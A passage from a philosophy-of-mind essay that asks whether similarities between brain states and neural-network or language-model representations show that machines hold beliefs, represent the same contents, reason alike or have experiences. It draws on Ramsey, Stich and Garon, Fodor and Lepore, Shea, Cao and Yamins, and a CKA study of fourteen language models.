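A match between brains and networks could also be evidence that people have no beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this follows if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network. They said everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and each able to have effects while the others have none. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, and it makes sense to ask which one led her to go.

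Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It learned all 16 and also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. Each of the network's 73 weights and constants helps to store many sentences, so Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's memory of one particular sentence caused an answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact.

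Ramsey and colleagues also thought that the countless different networks that could store the fact that dogs have fur would have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. If so, people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a real psychological category. If separately trained networks do converge on similar internal states, they have something in common, and this part of the argument fails.

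The argument is conditional, since Ramsey and colleagues didn't claim that human memory works like their network, which they called a toy. They also conceded that discovering a hidden system of separate states would seriously undermine their case, but thought critics had to show that such a system was likely.

Some later experiments on language models point that way. The competing representations of Paris and New York are a little like Alice's two reasons, since researchers can strengthen one and observe the effect. But these representations are activations, and Ramsey and colleagues argued against identifying beliefs with activations, because people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about something else, whereas a pattern of activation soon disappears. A transformer keeps its activations for earlier words, so what it has read about Anna's cup can last for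 a whole conversation. But what it learned in training is in its weights, where the evidence is more mixed. In 2022 Kevin Meng and others changed individual facts in a language model by editing its weights, but later work found that such edits often fail to change the model's answers about what follows from the new fact.

If brains and networks turned out to match, and neither contained separate beliefs, we could conclude either that people have no beliefs or that beliefs don't have to be separate. William Lycan, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote, favours the second option. He expects the word "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, by this standard, phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off) would exist and be oxygen. But they admit that there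 is no general rule for telling when a new theory shows that the old theory's subject doesn't exist and when it only corrects mistakes about it.

Dispositional views face less of a threat here. On these views, Henry has forgotten about the keys if he no longer says or does what someone who remembered would, however his brain stored the information. But they make it harder to explain which of Alice's reasons led her to go to the office. Anyone who argues from a match that machines have beliefs must also support the human half of the comparison, because the argument assumes that the state found in the brain is what makes people believers.

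### Do matching states mean the same thing?

Network A records the marble's location as one of three points. Another network could use the same three points to record the location of a hat. If we paired "marble in the basket" with "hat in the basket" and so on, the two networks would get a perfect score on every similarity measure, even though one represents where a marble is and the other where a hat is.

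Philosophers argued about this long before the Platonic representation hypothesis. Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are regions in a many-dimensional space, so two people have similar concepts if their regions have similar positions. In 1998 Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell seemed to provide a way to measure that similarity. They measured the distances between activations within each network and compared them across networks, much as representational similarity analysis does. Networks that had learned the same sorting task arranged their inputs in similar ways, even with different numbers of hidden units and different input codes. Churchland called this a decisive answer to his critics.

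Two of those critics, Fodor and Lepore, replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions in Churchland's own example are properties of faces, such as nose width, while those in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are the activity of units. It would take a further argument to show that states with similar positions in a space of unit activity have similar contents.

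Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are similar only in some respect. If one dimension of the space for faces stood for the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, faces that were close together in the space would no longer look alike. People know different things about the same subject. One person may know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The geometry doesn't determine how much this difference should count when we compare their concepts of Nebraska, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* likewise concludes that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't settle the matter. Fodor and Lepore accept that theories which require identical contents have the same problem as Churchland's.

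Similarity of content is especially unhelpful for comparing beliefs. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, as Fodor and Lepore remark, but an animal needs to react quite differently to the two. Likewise, the belief that the marble is in the basket is very similar to the belief that it is in the box, but only one is true, and Sally would look in a different place depending on which she held. A model could match the brain well across thousands of sentences and still confuse these two beliefs.

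Most of the recent comparisons avoid the problem of the marble and the hat, because researchers give both systems the same sentences or pictures. But two systems can respond alike to the same inputs while tracking different things. Say a child tracks where the marble is, and a network tracks which hiding place the story mentioned last. If every story describes the marble's moves in order, the child and the network will always agree. They will disagree only when a story mentions the moves out of order, as in "The marble is in the box. Before that, it was in the basket."

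*The Concept of Representation in ML* relates this difficulty to Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a horse seen in poor light produces the brain state that dogs normally produce. We would normally say the state represents a dog and the observer is mistaken. But the state also correlates with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that, the observer is not mistaken. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents, so a theory that relies only on correlation can't explain how a belief could be false. Comparing the state with a similar one in a machine doesn't help, because the same question arises about the machine's state.

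One influential answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it got this function because doing so helped earlier members of the species or helped the individual during learning. On this account, even a perfect match does not show that two systems represent the same things. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact molecular copy of a person. On the classical version of the theory, the copy's brain states represent nothing, because they have no history of selection or learning.

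Nicholas Shea's version is less strict. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, his 2018 theory allows the copy's states to gain content once it starts to interact with its surroundings and learn from success and failure. This also allows content in machines, which have no evolutionary past. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea had already developed a theory for simple networks, in which clusters of activations carry content. What a cluster represents depends on its inputs, the outputs it leads to and, in part, the circumstances in which it developed. He didn't think this theory could account for conceptual thought, which presumably includes Sally's belief about the marble.

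If a representation's content depends partly on its use and history, a similarity score omits much of what we need to know. For instance, the value slot that Steele and colleagues found contains "blue" whether the cup is really blue or Anna only believes it is. A brain area could match the slot closely and still supply a process that uses the colour quite differently.

The history of these states may matter even more. People's internal states about cups developed partly because they helped people find cups and pick them up. A language model's states developed because they helped it predict text, so one could argue that they represent how people write about cups. That argument is weaker for a model trained further on tasks whose outcome depends on more than words. We couldn't determine from a match with the brain whether the model's states represent cups or how people write about them.

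*The Concept of Representation in ML* criticises the Platonic hypothesis on similar grounds. Matching activations may show only that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To show that models represent the same reality, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content and show how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. For a brain and a model, they would have to do this for both and find that the causes, uses and histories of the two states match in whatever ways determine content.

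### Does prediction explain?

Cao and Yamins adapt an argument from the philosophy of science when they compare their evidence to the X-ray photographs of DNA. Scientific realists hold that it would be a miracle if our best theories made so many correct predictions without being at least roughly true. Cao and Yamins argue that it would likewise be a miracle if networks trained only to label photographs could predict the activity of monkey neurons without sharing important features with monkey brains. They also mention that Maxwell's equations, which were derived from measurements of electricity and magnetism, turned out to give the speed of light.

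The philosopher Colin Howson objected that the realist's argument assumes that false theories rarely make successful predictions. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this assumption. Let p be the probability, before any comparison, that a network works like the brain in the relevant respect. Let s be the chance of a good match if it does, and c the chance of an equally good match if it doesn't. After a good match, the probability that the network works like the brain is

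ps / (ps + (1 − p)c)

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, this comes to 0.91 if c is 0.01, but only 0.25 if c is 0.3.

Cao and Yamins accept that the argument works only for difficult predictions, where c is small. They make a good case that predicting neurons in the visual system is difficult, since so many other models did worse. The predictions about belief have mostly been easier. Hennig and colleagues reproduced the dopamine responses of mice with three quite different models, so c was not small for those responses. Word position and word rate predicted some brain recordings of language about as well as trained language models did, so c was not small there either.

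Even in vision, critics deny that prediction amounts to explanation. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues review the dispute in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks don't categorise objects as people do, for example because they rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism when complex systems process complex stimuli.

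In a 2022 experiment, Sexton and Love translated activity from different visual areas into a network's activations and tested how well the network could then categorise. Even activity from the earlier areas supported categorisation only when they fed it into a late layer. This counts against the idea that each layer does the work of one visual area, an idea that successful layer-by-layer predictions had seemed to support.

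Colaço and colleagues think the question "Do networks explain?" is too vague to answer. Some explanations describe the causes operating inside a system, while others describe the constraints that shaped it. Any model is also partial, and can help explain one thing about vision but not another. So the texture problem counts against particular networks as explanations of how people categorise, but it doesn't show that networks explain nothing.

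Networks that learned to predict strings of letters could help explain why any brain that has to anticipate hidden events would represent their probabilities, even if the brain calculates those probabilities by other steps. Attention in these networks and Bayes' rule arrive at nearly the same beliefs in different ways. But the networks couldn't explain how a person works out what Sally thinks. That would require a model whose parts correspond to the parts of the brain that work it out.

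In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins propose that researchers map a model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one individual's brain onto another's, so that they don't demand a closer match from a model than from a second brain. They also say researchers have to choose a description that leaves out irrelevant detail but is complete enough to run. Colaço and colleagues add that researchers must say which features of the model they attribute to the brain, since nobody expects, for instance, a layer to have as many units as a brain area has neurons.

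A researcher could propose that people, like Qwen, first detect that a belief is out of date and then retrieve the old location, without proposing that people have attention heads. Disrupting one of these steps in people and seeing whether the other survives would test this idea much better than predicting brain scans accurately. The experiments that altered activity in the temporoparietal junction already come close to such a test.

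### Do systems that represent alike also reason alike?

Two networks might represent the same facts but make different predictions from them. Both might represent that the marble is in the box and that Sally was out of the room when Anne moved it there from the basket, yet one could predict that Sally will look in the basket and the other that she will look in the box.

A network with two layers and no activation function makes the point precisely. Its internal state is **h** = W₁**x** and its output is **y** = W₂**h**. Changing W₂ alters the output and leaves the internal state as it was. Conversely, for any invertible matrix M,

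(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁

so a network can rearrange its internal states in any reversible linear way and still give the same outputs. Lukas Braun and others proved in 2025 that similarity of representation and similarity of function can come apart completely in networks of this general type.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models can have one without the other. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' activations at the end of each problem, before the models wrote anything. They also checked some results on two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion weights. The table shows the average CKA between pairs of models. The comparisons use different selections of layers, so figures can be compared only within a row.

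| First condition | CKA | Second condition | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 models solved | 0.897 | Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 | Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | Trained models | 0.612 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, and pairs that gave different answers were more alike (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was the exception. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed at it have to work similarly, as the contravariance principle would predict. They acknowledge thinking of this explanation after seeing the results.

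Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of encoding problems but not a way of reasoning about them. Their main evidence is the large drop in similarity after the decision, which is less clear than it looks. They placed the decision at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Such probes were weak. When they trained a probe on one model and tested it on another, it was right 66 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. The last layers also prepare the next word or piece of a word, and different models divide text into different pieces, so the differences there may partly reflect output format. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

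Usama and Chang also removed the directions that carried information about whether an answer would be correct. This changed only 1.5 percent of the models' predictions, or 5.5 percent in a larger test. They infer that the models share this information but make little use of it. But if the probes found so little information, we would expect removing it to have little effect.

Untrained models can't solve anything, yet they were more alike than the trained ones, so a high CKA between two transformers is no evidence that they reason in the same way. This study doesn't establish how differently they reason, however. To infer shared reasoning, we would have to know that both systems go on to use the shared state in the same way. Researchers can test this with two models by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, but nobody can join a model to a human brain this way. Usama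 and Chang cite experiments in which joining two models worked in the early or middle layers and failed in the late ones.

### Does a match show that a machine experiences anything?

Nayebi comes closest to this question when he discusses emotion. Suppose Anne puts toys away in the box on some days and in the basket on others. An agent that bets well on where the toys are must remember which kind of day it is, even when the room looks the same. Nayebi proves a general version of this claim and compares the role of such lasting states, which influence many decisions at once, to that of emotions in animals. But he presents this as a claim about how an agent is organised, not about what anything feels like. His theorems also favour features that some theories of consciousness emphasise, such as specialised modules, but he draws no conclusion about consciousness because those theories need more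 evidence. He adds that subjective experience might depend on how the components combine, though he thinks this less likely because different brains can produce similar behaviour.

His caution is justified, since the theorems constrain only which situations an agent's memory distinguishes. To infer experience from a match, we would have to assume that experience depends only on the features that matched. If experience depends on an agent's whole organisation, a match in one kind of memory covers a small part of what matters, and if it depends on living tissue, the match is irrelevant.

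Human belief is also a poor starting point for the inference. People still believe that kangaroos are marsupials while they are asleep, when the belief presumably feels like nothing. A machine could have a state exactly like that one without experiencing anything. If Schwitzgebel is right that a tendency to feel surprised is part of believing, we would first need to know whether a machine can feel anything before we could say that it fully believes the marble is in the basket.
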